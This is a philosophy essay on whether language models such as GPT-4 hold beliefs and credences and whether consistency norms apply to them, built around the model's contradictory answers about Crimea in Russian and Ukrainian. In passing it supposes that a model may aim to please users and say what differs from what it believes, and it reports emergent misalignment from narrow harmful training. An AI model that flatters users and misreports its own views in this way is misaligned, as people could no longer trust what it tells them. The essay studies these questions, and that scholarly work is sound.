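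Teleosemantic theories explain what a state represents by what it is for. Millière and Buckner give the example of a state in a frog's brain that is usually caused by flies and occasionally by bees. If the state represented whatever causes it, it would mean "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. But if evolution kept the state because it detected flies, then its function is to detect flies, and it is wrong when a bee triggers it. The state has this function even though evolution rewarded only survival and reproduction.

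Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training a language model resembles natural selection closely enough for the same reasoning to apply. Weights that reduce prediction error tend to persist, as do traits that increase fitness. They do not think it matters that mutations are random while training adjusts weights toward lower error. If they are right, and a state helps a pretrained model predict text by tracking Warsaw's location, then tracking that location is the state's function. The state would be in error if it put Warsaw in the wrong place, even when the mistake did not make the prediction worse.

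This does not yet show that pretrained models have beliefs. A pretrained model also has to predict what authors write when they are wrong, so many of its states may have the function of tracking what authors think. A state can also have the function of representing something correctly without being a belief. For example, a detective can be right or wrong about what follows from a suspect's story without believing the story.

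Philosophers disagree about which parts of training can give a model's states functions that concern the world. According to Millière and Buckner, Butlin has argued that predicting tokens does not look like a suitable objective for this. Mollo and Millière hold that post-training can do it when raters reward factual accuracy, which supports Hofweber and colleagues on their main point. But Mollo and Millière disagree with them about perception, holding that connecting a model to images or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient. Millière and Buckner also mention that designers' intentions might fix the functions of some artificial systems. If so, training history alone would not settle the matter, and the two companies with identical models could again have built one model that has beliefs and one that doesn't.

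### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson think this history doesn't matter, because only behaviour counts. On Goldstein and Levinstein's account of the view, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for the actions to promote those goals. A system can't have beliefs without desires or desires without beliefs, and if one of two identical models has them, so does the other.

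In the argument from truth, Hofweber and colleagues first ask whether a system has beliefs, and then whether a norm of consistency applies to them. For an interpretationist, a system that is not largely coherent has no beliefs, because no set of beliefs and desires would explain its behaviour. A system can therefore break the norm only if it is coherent on most other matters. GPT-4 could be irrational about Crimea if it was coherent on most related matters, for instance if it placed the peninsula in the Black Sea whatever language it was asked in. If its answers changed with the language on every subject, it would have no beliefs, and so would be arational rather than irrational.

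Smolin and Wilder predicted the responses of capable models fairly well from a single inferred degree of belief, which is the kind of evidence an interpretationist looks for. Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious, because interpretationism requires a system to act on its beliefs. They answer the objection that producing text is too little action by arguing that a human being who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires. They also cite an experiment by Mei and colleagues with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. GPT-3 tended to offer more if it had earlier been the player receiving offers.

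Coding agents, which are language models with access to files and software tools, provide richer evidence. They break a task into steps, write code, test it, and revise the plan when a test fails. A natural explanation is that the agent believes the fault is in a certain file and wants to repair it. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that the user supplies the goal, and that current agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones. Their behaviour also depends on pretraining, post-training, and the developer's and user's instructions, with no clear order of priority among them.

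Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat to the claim that language models have beliefs. Small changes in a question can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to explain that behaviour by one set of goals and beliefs. They suggest two possible replies. The first is that each session may create a separate agent, so an agent playing chess in one session would not care about a poem that another agent wrote in an earlier session. The second is that the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and what it says differs from what it believes.

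Either reply would remove the contradiction about Crimea. If each conversation creates its own agent, then one agent believed that Crimea is a territory of Russia, another believed that it is a territory of Ukraine, and both were consistent. But then consistency can never be required across conversations, and each agent lasts only as long as its conversation. If GPT-4 was pleasing its users, then neither those two answers nor any others it gives are good evidence of what it believes. Goldstein and Levinstein do not choose between these replies, and they leave open whether language models have beliefs.

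Dispositionalism is a related but less demanding view, on which an agent believes a claim if it is disposed to behave as if the claim were true. A system can easily be disposed to behave as if a claim were true in one setting and false in another. A dispositionalist could say that such a system believes both the claim and its negation, which would violate the norm of consistency, or that its dispositions are too mixed for it to believe either. As with interpretationism, it doesn't matter whether the dispositions come from pretraining or post-training.

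Cappelen and Dever, as Millière and Buckner describe their view, start from how people ordinarily talk about chatbots. They argue that people speak literally when they say a chatbot answered their question, and that only something with beliefs and intentions can answer. Anyone justified in saying that the chatbot answered is therefore also justified in ascribing beliefs and intentions to it. This argument depends on how literally people speak. A fictionalist holds that they are engaging in a useful pretence, like someone who says her satnav thinks she is in a field. Both readings are consistent with the fact that GPT-4 "answered" in two languages.

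### Belief as an internal representation

Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look inside the model. The usual ways of finding out what a person believes work badly for language models. One can offer a person a dollar if it rains or a dollar if it snows and see which bet she takes, but a language model cannot receive the dollar, and it is unclear that it would care. In return, researchers have something they lack with people, namely complete access to the system's internal states. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less probable, and that the model uses to work out what to say. They propose four criteria for calling such a representation belief-like:

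- Accuracy: it should track the truth.
- Coherence: it should be logically consistent.
- Uniformity: the same method should be able to read it across different subjects.
- Use: the model should rely on it in producing its output.

Each criterion is a matter of degree, and the better a representation meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as a belief. None requires a particular training objective, so a pretrained model could in principle meet all four.

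Researchers read such representations with probes, which are small separate programs that predict some fact using only a model's internal activity. The best-known success is with Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes could predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered this activity to match a different position, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly, so the model was using the information. It is less clear that the model was coherent, because later work suggests that it relies on a large collection of local rules, some of which conflict, and combines their results into a usually reliable prediction.

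Beliefs about Crimea would be harder to find than beliefs about Othello, a closed world in which a few rules determine everything. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that other researchers had built to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. According to Millière and Buckner, these probes performed worse than chance on the negations of the statements they had been trained on. The probes may have detected something that often accompanies truth, such as being a simple affirmative sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia. A probe that marks both a claim and its denial as true has probably not found the model's beliefs, if it has any, so it would be a mistake to blame the model for the incoherence.

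If coherence is a criterion for belief, it is hard to measure whether a model's beliefs are consistent, because researchers who reject every incoherent readout as not belief-like will never find an incoherent belief. It helps to treat the criteria for belief as matters of degree. A representation that is accurate, used across many subjects and coherent in most of them could then count as belief, and it would be fair to call its remaining contradictions irrational.

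### Sceptics

Some philosophers think the search is hopeless. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that developers train a model from start to finish to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has would be about the statistical correlations between tokens. On this view, GPT-4 has at most compatible beliefs about which words follow a question in Russian and which follow one in Ukrainian, rather than contradictory beliefs about Crimea.

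That would explain the two answers, but the argument commits the redescription fallacy. Othello-GPT is a counterexample to that form of argument, since it learned only from sequences of moves yet came to track the board. Human feedback also appears in the argument only as a way of determining the "correct" completion. If a completion counts as correct because it is true, the feedback adds a standard that the statistics of the corpus do not contain.

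Other sceptics cite the contradictions themselves. Goldstein and Levinstein describe this as part of the view that language models are "stochastic parrots", which repeat patterns without understanding them. On this view, a model that agrees with contradictory premises in different conversations understands neither. But people also contradict themselves, so the inference needs a reason for treating the model's contradictions differently. In *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, Browning and Theunissen (2026) compare the problem to one in the social sciences, where researchers have long asked whether to call strange behaviour in another culture irrational. They argue that the pragmatic approaches developed there also help with language models, and can show when behaviour is irrational and needs an explanation in non-rational terms. The Crimea answers seem to need such an explanation, since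 the language of the question is more useful for predicting them than any belief one might ascribe to GPT-4.

Grace Helton's argument, which Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, gives a further reason for doubt. She holds that people have a belief only if they ought to revise it given strong evidence against it, and that they ought to revise it only if they can. A model's weights stay fixed after training, so what they store would not count as belief. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model adapts to what it reads within a conversation, so its active representations may be beliefs even if its stored ones are not. If that is right, norms of rationality apply to the active representations but not to the stored ones. Two conversations about Crimea would then contain two sets of beliefs, with no underlying set in the weights that ought to be consistent.

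### One network, many characters

It is also unclear whose beliefs they would be. Shanahan and colleagues (2023) argued that a chatbot is best understood as playing a role. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops a similar view, in which a network learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and post-training then brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Chatbot users are talking to the Assistant, which is something like a character in a story that the network generates. A good predictor of the pages by Dora, Emil and Fay would already simulate characters in a simple way when it worked out which of them was writing. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the Assistant as a character with its own goals, beliefs and values.

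If beliefs belong to personas, each persona's beliefs only have to be consistent with one another. A novelist can put an astronomer and a flat-earther in the same book without contradicting herself or making either character inconsistent. Likewise, a network that plays a Russian official in one conversation and a Ukrainian official in another violates no norm. But in the simplest version of the Crimea test, nobody asked GPT-4 to play an official, and if the same Assistant answered in both languages, it contradicted itself.

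Whether contradictory answers come from the same Assistant depends on how one counts personas. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. A persona's behaviour may vary with the situation, but its values must be consistent. If its factual beliefs also had to be consistent, contradictory answers would always show that two personas were at work, and no persona could break the coherence norm. It seems better to identify the Assistant another way, for instance by the post-training that produced it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes a view on which post-training shapes the Assistant from fragments of many speakers' personas. An Assistant formed that way could easily hold inconsistent opinions.

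A persona can also change during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes Meta's Llama 3.3 70B drifting away from the Assistant persona as it talks to a simulated user in emotional distress. A contradiction between the beginning and end of such a conversation might result from a change of persona.

Ascribing beliefs to characters at all is a problem, because a character such as Sherlock Holmes believes things only in the stories about him. *The Assistant Axis* describes post-training as producing a model that is adept at predicting what the Assistant might say. If that is accurate, post-training for truthfulness may not do what Hofweber and colleagues need. It may produce a network that represents very well what a truthful character would say, and such a representation is correct when it fits the character. Truth would then be the standard for the Assistant's beliefs within the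 story, but the network's own states would still be closer to imagining. Chalmers (2025) distinguishes a model that merely plays a role from one that has realised it, and the argument from truth seems to require that the network has realised the Assistant.

The network might also have beliefs or goals that belong to no character. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *The Persona Selection Model* wrote that how anyone would notice this kind of agency was an especially important question. One experiment comes close to testing for such beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin. They used probes to measure how strongly the models internally represented claims as true. On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true statement scores 1. The important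 claims were false ones that the character would have believed, such as that an ether transmits light.

Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers written in character made it adopt the character's identity in 98.4% of its replies to questions about who it was. Yet the training raised the model's internal scores for the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. When researchers inserted such a claim into the model's reply and then told it that many experts disagreed, it stood by the claim only 14.2% of the time. Instructions to play the character also changed what the model said far more than they changed its internal scores. The role did have some effect on those scores, since falsehoods that the character would have believed scored higher than comparable falsehoods that the character would have rejected. On the whole, though, the model resembled an actor who plays a character without adopting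 the character's beliefs.

More thorough training had more effect. In one method, the researchers wrote a short description of a character's outlook and trained the model to answer accordingly, and then to describe itself in character. The model then stood by the character's false beliefs 62.3% of the time, and their score rose by 0.124. The largest change, a rise of 0.28 in the score of false claims about historical atrocities, came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on many other subjects. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may measure something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. If the probes do measure belief, then the network usually keeps one view while it plays different characters, and it could be held to consistency and still play characters who disagree.

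Researchers with access to a model's internal states could test the Crimea case in the same way, by comparing the probe's scores for the same claim in Russian and in Ukrainian. If the scores agreed but the model's answers differed, the model would have one view, and at least one of its answers would misreport it. If the scores differed between languages, the model might have contradictory beliefs about Crimea or none at all, and researchers could not tell which from the probe alone.

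## The argument that inconsistent training data exempt a model

Suppose that GPT-4 had beliefs about Crimea, and that the same thinker held them in both languages. One could still defend its two answers. GPT-4 learned from people who disagree about Crimea, so it may seem unfair to demand more agreement from it than its teachers showed. Hofweber and colleagues raise this defence as a problem for applying coherence norms to language models. In steps, the argument is:

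1. Whether a model's states are as they should be depends only on how well they serve the task for which developers trained it.
2. That task is to capture the corpus.
3. The corpus is inconsistent.
4. Anything that captures an inconsistent corpus well is itself inconsistent.
5. So a model whose states are as they should be is inconsistent.
6. A norm does not apply to a model if complying with it would stop the model's states from being as they should be.
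7. So the norm of consistency does not apply to the model.

Hofweber and colleagues don't state step 6 separately, but they rely on it when they object that demanding coherence of such a model goes against "what it fundamentally aims to do".

If the argument works, the model doesn't need an excuse for being inconsistent, because the coherence norm doesn't apply to it, just as it doesn't apply to a toaster. A pupil whose two textbooks give different dates for a battle, and who ends up believing both, has an excuse but isn't exempt. Her beliefs are still inconsistent, and she should drop at least one of them.

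Hofweber and colleagues accept the argument for pretrained models but reject it for models post-trained for truthfulness. Such a model has the further task of producing true text, and its beliefs can serve that task only if they are true. Inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true, so the norm of consistency applies. They therefore deny only step 2, and only for post-trained models. Several other steps are weaker than they allow, even for pretrained models.

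### Capturing a disagreement without joining it

The corpus is inconsistent in the sense that its authors make claims that cannot all be true, but the facts about what they wrote are consistent. For example, it is true both that Russian pages place Crimea in Russia and that Ukrainian pages place it in Ukraine. Pretraining rewards a model for capturing such facts.

A faithful model of an inconsistent corpus need not be inconsistent itself. Someone who believes that Russian outlets assert p and that Ukrainian outlets assert not-p has two beliefs that are consistent with each other, and neither commits her to a view about p. Degrees of belief that match the share of authors who accept each sentence can also be coherent, because those shares obey the axioms of probability if every author is consistent and has an opinion on every sentence.

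A defender of the argument can reply that a pretrained model doesn't write "Russian outlets assert that p", but writes p when it continues a Russian page and not-p when it continues a Ukrainian one. That is true, and a model that didn't do this would be a worse predictor. But the norm of consistency applies to beliefs, so contradictory outputs violate it only if they express beliefs. A court interpreter may say in one morning that the defendant was at home and that he was not, because she is translating two witnesses who disagree. Nobody accuses her of contradicting herself. Her beliefs would be inconsistent if she believed both witnesses, but her job doesn't require her to do so.

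The argument therefore faces a dilemma. If a pretrained model's outputs are like the interpreter's sentences, they don't express its own beliefs, so their inconsistency breaks no norm. If they do express its beliefs, predicting well does not explain why those beliefs should be allowed to conflict, since the model could have predicted just as well by keeping track of who says what.

Perhaps a model could not, in practice, match inconsistent text and remain coherent. It has a limited number of weights, and it might predict best by storing p for some contexts and not-p for others, without recording who holds either opinion. Some corpora also create more pressure toward incoherence than others. When different people discuss different sentences, matching the text can require near-certainty in three sentences that cannot all be true. Hofweber and colleagues themselves expect that sufficiently incoherent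 text could give a model credences above 50% in both a claim and its denial.

These are only possibilities, however, and the argument succeeds only if accurate prediction requires inconsistent states. Whether prediction even favours such states depends on the corpus and the model, and one would have to look inside the model to find out. In Krestnikov's experiments, models gained nothing by preferring correct solutions over a coherent false rule. This shows that prediction doesn't force a model to pick the true side, but not that it forces a model to accept both.

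### The task and the standard

The claim that a model's task alone sets the standard for its states would clearly be false if it were made about a person and his job. A speechwriter who works for two rival candidates has to argue for both, but his own beliefs about tax policy still have to be consistent, because his employers do not decide what counts as a good belief. One can reply that he had beliefs before he had the job, while a pretrained model has only its training. But if Goldstein and Levinstein are right that a state can have the function of tracking Warsaw's location although training rewarded only prediction, then standards other than the task can apply to a pretrained model's states.

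If Hofweber and colleagues are right that the task sets the standard, the inconsistency of the corpus makes no difference. Developers could pretrain a model on one enormous fantasy saga in which no two sentences conflict. The model would predict the saga badly if it contradicted it. But on their account the model would have no beliefs, because truth is not part of its purpose, so it would be as arational as a model trained on the web. On the same account, a model that developers have trained for truthfulness is subject to coherence norms, however contradictory its corpus was.

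Hofweber and colleagues write that a model should not be required to be coherent unless its training data are coherent. But on their own account, coherent data are neither necessary nor sufficient for this requirement to apply. The requirement depends on whether truth was part of the purpose of training, and inconsistent data are at most a sign that it was not. The argument from inconsistent data is therefore redundant for pretrained models, because they are already exempt on the ground that they have no beliefs.

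### A model with two tasks

Post-training does not erase what a model learned from the corpus, and Hofweber and colleagues think it doesn't cancel the original task of modeling that corpus either. On their account, a model such as ChatGPT is required both to be truthful and to model its training data. These requirements conflict if the data are inconsistent. This complicates tests of how rational a model is. It also seems to give the exemption argument some support in post-trained models, because if matching the corpus is still part of the task, perhaps some of the contradictions are still permitted.

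The requirements to match the corpus and to be coherent probably do not conflict. A model could represent what the Russian and the Ukrainian outlets each assert, as a good historian does, and believe only one side or neither. The requirement to match the corpus also probably does not survive post-training, which deliberately moves a model's probabilities away from those of the corpus. When a chatbot replies politely to a rude question, nobody considers the reply a malfunction, even though web pages would have continued with an insult. Matching the corpus looks more like a stage in building the model than a lasting obligation.

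Even a real conflict in the training data would not release the model from the norm. An accountant who receives contradictory invoices must still produce books that balance, because the books serve the same purpose. She can query an invoice or leave the item open, and she may be excused if she gets it wrong. It would be odd to require coherence if no model could achieve it, but Betz and Richardson removed many contradictions from their small models without changing the corpus, so a contradictory corpus does not make improvement impossible.

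Hofweber and colleagues make a remark about model editing that counts against the exemption. Engineers can change a single belief by altering a model's weights directly. This change is not rational from the model's point of view, because it comes from outside and is not a response to evidence. Hofweber and colleagues nevertheless hold that if the model aims at truth, the resulting state has to be coherent, however it came about. If this is right for a belief that an engineer inserted, it is hard to see why a belief from a contradictory web page should be different.

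### Learning from people and learning from the world

Hofweber and colleagues argue that the norm applies to human beings because people learn from the world, which contains no contradictions, so their beliefs should contain none either. They contrast this with a pretrained model, which learns from text that contains many contradictions. They anticipate the objection that human evidence also conflicts, and reply that this evidence is still about a consistent world.

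The same answer applies to text. Russian and Ukrainian journalists live in the same world, and the treaties, maps, eyewitness reports and propaganda in a corpus all came out of events in that world. If a person can learn about a consistent world from conflicting evidence, there is no obvious reason why a model can't do the same from conflicting text, though text may be a worse guide than sight.

People also learn a great deal solely from what others write and say. Someone who has never left Ohio may have firm beliefs about Crimea that she got from newspapers, teachers and friends, some of whom disagree with each other. If coherence norms applied only to beliefs from consistent sources, she would have to be consistent about her own street but could contradict herself about Crimea, and nobody accepts that.

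Littlejohn (2014) sets out the rationale for conciliationism, roughly the view that a thinker should become less confident when an equally good judge disagrees with her. If two people are equally informed, careful and reliable, she would have taken either at their word before looking into a question herself. If they then reach incompatible conclusions, this suggests that the question is too hard for both of them, not only that one of them slipped. The Ohioan whose two equally respectable newspapers disagree about Crimea should therefore be less sure of what each one reports, but this reasoning doesn't allow her to believe both.

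She might still end up believing both without having been foolish. In a dissertation, Johnston discusses how a rational person could come to have inconsistent beliefs, and defends this possibility against an objection from Niko Kolodny, a leading sceptic about coherence norms. She may have read one newspaper at twenty and the other at forty, trusted each for good reasons, and never compared them. This would make her easier to forgive, but she would still need to resolve the inconsistency once she noticed it.

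One can better defend the contrast by dropping the claim about sources and considering what each learner has to get right. The Ohioan uses the newspaper to find out about Crimea, so a false report doesn't serve her purpose. A pretrained model has to predict the report itself, and a false report is as good for that as a true one. Even though the text came out of a consistent world, nothing in pretraining penalises a model for misrepresenting that world as long as it predicts the text.

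Experience may add to the difference. Someone who believes both that a bridge is north of a mill and that it is south of it can go to the river and check, whereas a pretrained model can compare text only with more text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes a similar worry, called the isolation objection, about theories on which beliefs are justified by fitting together. If experience plays no essential part in justification, it is unclear why a coherent system of beliefs should be a guide to reality. Some defenders of these theories reply that several witnesses who agree in court can establish a fact that none could establish alone. Agreement among web texts can offer some support in the same way, but much less if the texts were copied from one another.

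Pretrained models do differ from people in what they are answerable to, but this difference doesn't support the original argument. It exempts pretrained models because they aren't trained to be right about the world, so it would exempt them even if their training data were consistent. It also no longer separates models from people once post-training has made truth part of the task. The difference in experience shows only that a model has more trouble finding out which side is right. A prisoner whose only news comes from two opposed newspapers has the same trouble, and he still shouldn't believe both when they contradict each other.

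### Authority from truth

Whether contradictory training data could exempt a thinker depends on why anyone should be consistent. Philosophers disagree about this, and Hofweber and colleagues leave open whether coherence norms are independent or derive from norms about responding to reasons. In practice, they derive the need for consistency from the need for truth. False beliefs are defective, and inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true, so anyone with inconsistent beliefs has at least one defective belief.

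Counting true and false beliefs does not fully explain what is wrong with inconsistency. Suppose Ann believes that Paris is north of Warsaw, which is false, and Boris believes both this and its denial. Each has one false belief, but Boris also has a true one, so if only truth and falsehood count, he is no worse off than Ann and arguably better. Yet only Boris breaks the coherence norm. Unlike with Ann, we can tell that he has made a mistake without looking at a map.

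Inconsistency is a reliable symptom of error, but it may not be a fault in its own right. Kolodny has argued that there is no reason to be consistent as such. On his view, as Daoust reports it, what matters is having beliefs that are true, or likely to be true on the evidence, and avoiding those that are not. *Structural Rationality* describes a more general proposal, on which attitudes are incoherent if and only if they cannot all succeed. This works well enough for beliefs, which aim at truth, but a credence of 0.6 is neither true nor false, so that aim needs to be restated before it can support probabilism.

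If consistency gets its authority from truth, we need to know whether truth is the standard for a model's states. That depends on why developers chose the training text and what they rewarded afterwards, not on whether the text was consistent. Once truth is the standard, a contradictory corpus can explain a model's errors without exempting it from that standard, just as what Boris's geography teachers taught him could explain his.

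### Authority from what it is to have a belief

In *What is (in)coherence?*, Worsnip counts attitudes as incoherent if part of what it is to have them together is to be disposed to give up at least one of them under conditions of full transparency. These conditions hold when a thinker knows and consciously believes that she has the attitudes, isn't deceiving herself, and isn't keeping the attitudes in separate compartments of her mind.

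One of Worsnip's examples is a philosopher with a free Saturday. He prefers working on his article to volunteering at a homeless shelter. He prefers volunteering to watching television, which seems callous by comparison. But he is tired, and he prefers television to the article. He can keep all three preferences as long as he considers two options at a time. When he considers all three together, he will feel pressure to change something. If he doesn't, Worsnip thinks, these were never overall preferences, only partial desires. A model that, in three separate conversations, puts Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris and Paris north of Warsaw is in much the same position as the philosopher before he considers the options together.

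Beliefs work the same way. Worsnip's Fabian thinks that most women find him extremely attractive, though he is inclined to admit that his evidence is poor. He keeps the belief by not dwelling on the evidence. Whenever the doubts start, he goes for a drive with the music turned up. If he could calmly think about both at once, his supposed belief would be something weaker, such as a fantasy or a hope.

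Suppose GPT-4 were shown both its answers about Crimea. If it would then be disposed to give one up, it had inconsistent beliefs and the norm applied to it. If it would keep affirming both with no such disposition, at least one of the two states wasn't a belief, so there was no inconsistency of belief to criticise. The training data might explain either result. Text that keeps the two sides in different languages could explain why the answers seldom appear together, and text full of unresolved disputes could leave a model with no tendency to resolve them. In the latter case the model would be exempt because it had no belief about Crimea, and a model that lacked the tendency for some other reason would be exempt too.

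It is hard to tell whether a model meets Worsnip's condition. Pasting both answers into one conversation may not be an adequate test, since the model might treat its earlier answer as someone else's. It might also withdraw an answer because the user seems unhappy with it, which would not show a disposition to avoid contradiction. If transparency requires conscious belief, a model that is not conscious can never be in a state of transparency. A disposition can exist without ever showing, as a glass that nobody drops is still fragile, but it is hard to say what would count as evidence of one in a model.

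Asking a model what it believes won't settle whether it has contradictory beliefs. Worsnip considers the dialetheist, a philosopher who thinks that some contradictions are true and who claims to knowingly believe both p and not-p. He replies that people can be wrong about which attitudes they have, and that every substantive theory of belief implies that some people are. A model's statement that it believes both p and not-p, or that it has no beliefs, deserves no more deference than the dialetheist's claim.

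Worsnip's account also helps to separate coherence from the quality of a thinker's sources. If Tim wants a beer and walks to the fridge, an observer infers that he believes there is beer in it. She has to assume that Tim's attitudes fit together, since otherwise he might equally well believe that the fridge is empty and the beer is in the garage. She needn't assume that he has good grounds for his belief, which may rest on a vague memory. Similarly, someone who interprets a model has to assume some coherence, however unreliable she thinks the web pages behind its beliefs are.

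Worsnip compares the requirements of coherence with those of Victorian etiquette, which existed even if nobody has a reason to follow them. He doesn't claim that anyone has a reason to be coherent, so his account could show that the norm of consistency applies to a model while leaving open whether the model ought to follow it.

### Authority of its own

John Broome treats requirements of coherence as the requirements of rationality, separate from the question of what a thinker has reason to believe. His requirement against contradictory beliefs, quoted in *Rationality is not coherence* (Heinzelmann 2024), is that a thinker not believe a claim and its denial at the same time. The requirement does not refer to evidence, teachers or training data. If it applies to a model at all, it applies whatever the corpus contained, and the corpus can only explain why the model fails to comply.

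The requirement also doesn't oblige a model to forget any of its text. *Structural Rationality* distinguishes two ways of reading such requirements. On the narrow-scope reading, someone who has one attitude is required to have another, so if Darren believes that his evidence supports a flat Earth, he is required to believe that the Earth is flat. On the wide-scope reading, he is required only to avoid believing that his evidence supports a flat Earth while not believing that the Earth is flat, and he can do so by changing his mind about the evidence.

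Suppose a model believes both that Crimea is Russian and that Crimea is Ukrainian. On the narrow reading, each belief would require the model to give up the other, so what it ought to believe would depend on whichever beliefs the corpus left in it. On the wide reading, the model must only avoid holding both, and it can use the evidence to choose which to drop. The objection that coherence conflicts with learning from the corpus has little force against the wide reading, because a model can know every argument on both sides without believing both conclusions.

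Broome's answer is the clearest about the corpus but the least helpful for deciding whether the norm extends to models. Worsnip quotes Broome's admission that he is "forced to appeal largely to our intuitions" when identifying requirements. These intuitions are about people. Someone who finds GPT-4's answers about as irrational as the contents of a library will not have the same intuitions about the model, and Broome's method offers little to persuade her otherwise. Daoust reports that Broome is convinced the requirements are normative but has found no satisfactory argument for this.

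Other philosophers have suggested that people have reason to be coherent because coherence allows them to govern themselves or makes them intelligible to others. According to *Structural Rationality*, no such proposal has clearly escaped the objections that people can have the benefit without being coherent, or that they may have no reason to want the benefit. Intelligibility is a good reason for developers to aim for coherence in a language model, but it is less clear that it gives the model itself a reason to be coherent.

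### Authority borrowed from reasons

Kolodny (2005), in *Why be rational?*, denies that there is any general reason to comply with the requirements of rationality. He argues that these requirements seem to have authority because a person subject to one already believes that her reasons favour a certain attitude, and the pressure she feels comes from that belief. In later work, including *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?*, he attacks the "Myth of Formal Coherence", his name for the idea that some requirements are simply requirements that beliefs and intentions be formally coherent.

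According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Structural Rationality*, Kolodny is sceptical of requirements to have consistent beliefs and to adopt the means to one's ends, but he accepts requirements against akrasia, which is going against one's own judgment. When GPT-4 answered "Russia" in Russian, it noted that other states recognise Ukraine's claim. If it had believed that the evidence decisively favoured Ukraine and still believed that Crimea was Russian, Kolodny could have faulted it for akrasia.

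*Structural Rationality* discusses Kolodny's view alongside those of Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord, who explain incoherence in terms of reasons. Evidence can never sufficiently support both p and not-p, so someone who believes both must have at least one belief that her evidence does not sufficiently support, whatever her evidence is. This guarantee makes incoherence a distinct kind of failure, since a person can have one unsupported belief without being incoherent. But the norm against incoherence still gets all its authority from reasons.

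Contradictory evidence doesn't support contradictory beliefs, so a contradictory corpus doesn't exempt a model even on this answer, which makes the norm depend on the thinker's evidence. If half of a large set of equally reliable sources assert p and half assert not-p, they support suspending judgment. If the corpus is the model's evidence, then the model is in the same position as the Ohioan with her two newspapers.

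The view is harder to defend for credences. Suppose a body of evidence permits a credence in p of either 0.6 or 0.61, and so a credence in not-p of either 0.4 or 0.39. A thinker with 0.61 in p and 0.4 in not-p has two credences that her evidence permits, yet they sum to 1.01. If she is irrational, it isn't because either credence lacks support. Defenders of the view can deny that evidence ever permits more than one credence in a claim, or say that it permits only an imprecise credence covering a range, not a choice among precise ones. If neither reply works, a messy corpus might excuse small incoherences in a model's credences, but not a belief in both p and not-p.

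Heinzelmann argues that rationality consists in responding to reasons, because coherence norms can make demands that nobody could meet together. Her example is Agamemnon, who believes that he ought to sacrifice his daughter and that he ought not to. These beliefs do not contradict each other, because the denial of "he ought to" is "he need not", which is weaker than "he ought not to". One of Broome's norms requires people to intend what they believe they ought to do and can do, so Agamemnon must intend both to sacrifice her and not to, but another norm forbids contradictory intentions. He could satisfy both norms by giving up one of the beliefs, but Heinzelmann thinks that both beliefs are justified, because a goddess really has put him in this position. She writes, in effect, that it would be cruel for a theory of rationality to demand that he see his situation as less bleak than it is.

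Heinzelmann's second case is a dieter who orders dessert against her better judgment and also believes that she ought not to reconsider. The norm against akrasia requires her to intend to skip dessert and not to reconsider, while a norm of sticking to one's intentions requires her to intend to have it or to reconsider. Someone who responds to reasons can weigh her health against her host's feelings and choose. Heinzelmann reports that Broome replied, in correspondence, that people in such situations cannot be rational.

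Even if Heinzelmann is right that conflicting demands don't automatically make a thinker irrational, it doesn't follow that a model that has to match an inconsistent corpus and also be truthful is doing as well as anyone could. Both of her cases depend on norms about intentions. Agamemnon keeps to the norm against contradictory beliefs, and his evidence can support both of his beliefs only because both could be true. The claims that Crimea is a territory of Russia and that it is not cannot both be true, so no situation, however bleak, would make believing both a fitting response.

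Deriving consistency from reasons creates more difficulty for Hofweber and colleagues than for their opponents. They apply norms for beliefs held at a single time to models, but not norms for changing beliefs, because they doubt that present models have anything that counts as evidence. These positions are hard to combine if consistency is only a by-product of responding to evidence. If a model has no evidence, its beliefs can't be faulted for going against it, and holding both p and not-p no longer guarantees a failure to respond to evidence. Post-training for truthfulness would then not be enough to make the norm apply to a model. To keep their verdict, Hofweber and colleagues would have to derive consistency from something other than evidence, such as truth, or explain how a model can have evidence.

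A user who pastes a treaty into a conversation seems to give the model something like evidence, so the norm might apply to beliefs the model forms there. It is less clear whether the training corpus was evidence for the model or only caused its states, as a blow to the head can cause a belief without supporting it. If the corpus was only a cause, then on this view the norm would not apply to the model's stored beliefs, even if the corpus were entirely consistent.

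## Credence in language models and the argument for probabilistic coherence

A model may have beliefs without holding them with any particular strength. Probabilism is a norm about strength, so we can't show that a model violates it without first saying what the model's credences are. The probabilities a model computes can't simply be treated as its credences. Hofweber and colleagues point out that these probabilities attach to tokens, while credences attach to propositions. The probabilities also measure how likely a token is to come next in a text, which is different from how strongly anyone believes something.

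Suppose a model is given the words "Crimea is a territory of". The probability of "Russia" as the next token depends partly on how many writers would have put "the Russian Federation" or "great strategic importance" instead, so it reflects style as well as opinion. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a sentence doesn't measure credence either. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) gives the example of a sequence of 50 words that each have a probability of 0.8, which makes the probability of the whole sequence about 0.000014. By this measure, a model would count as disbelieving almost every long sentence, including obviously true ones.

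### The Minimal Assent Connection

Hofweber and colleagues propose to ask the model whether p is the case and to read its credence from the probability of its answers. They call this the Minimal Assent Connection. The simplest version uses one word:

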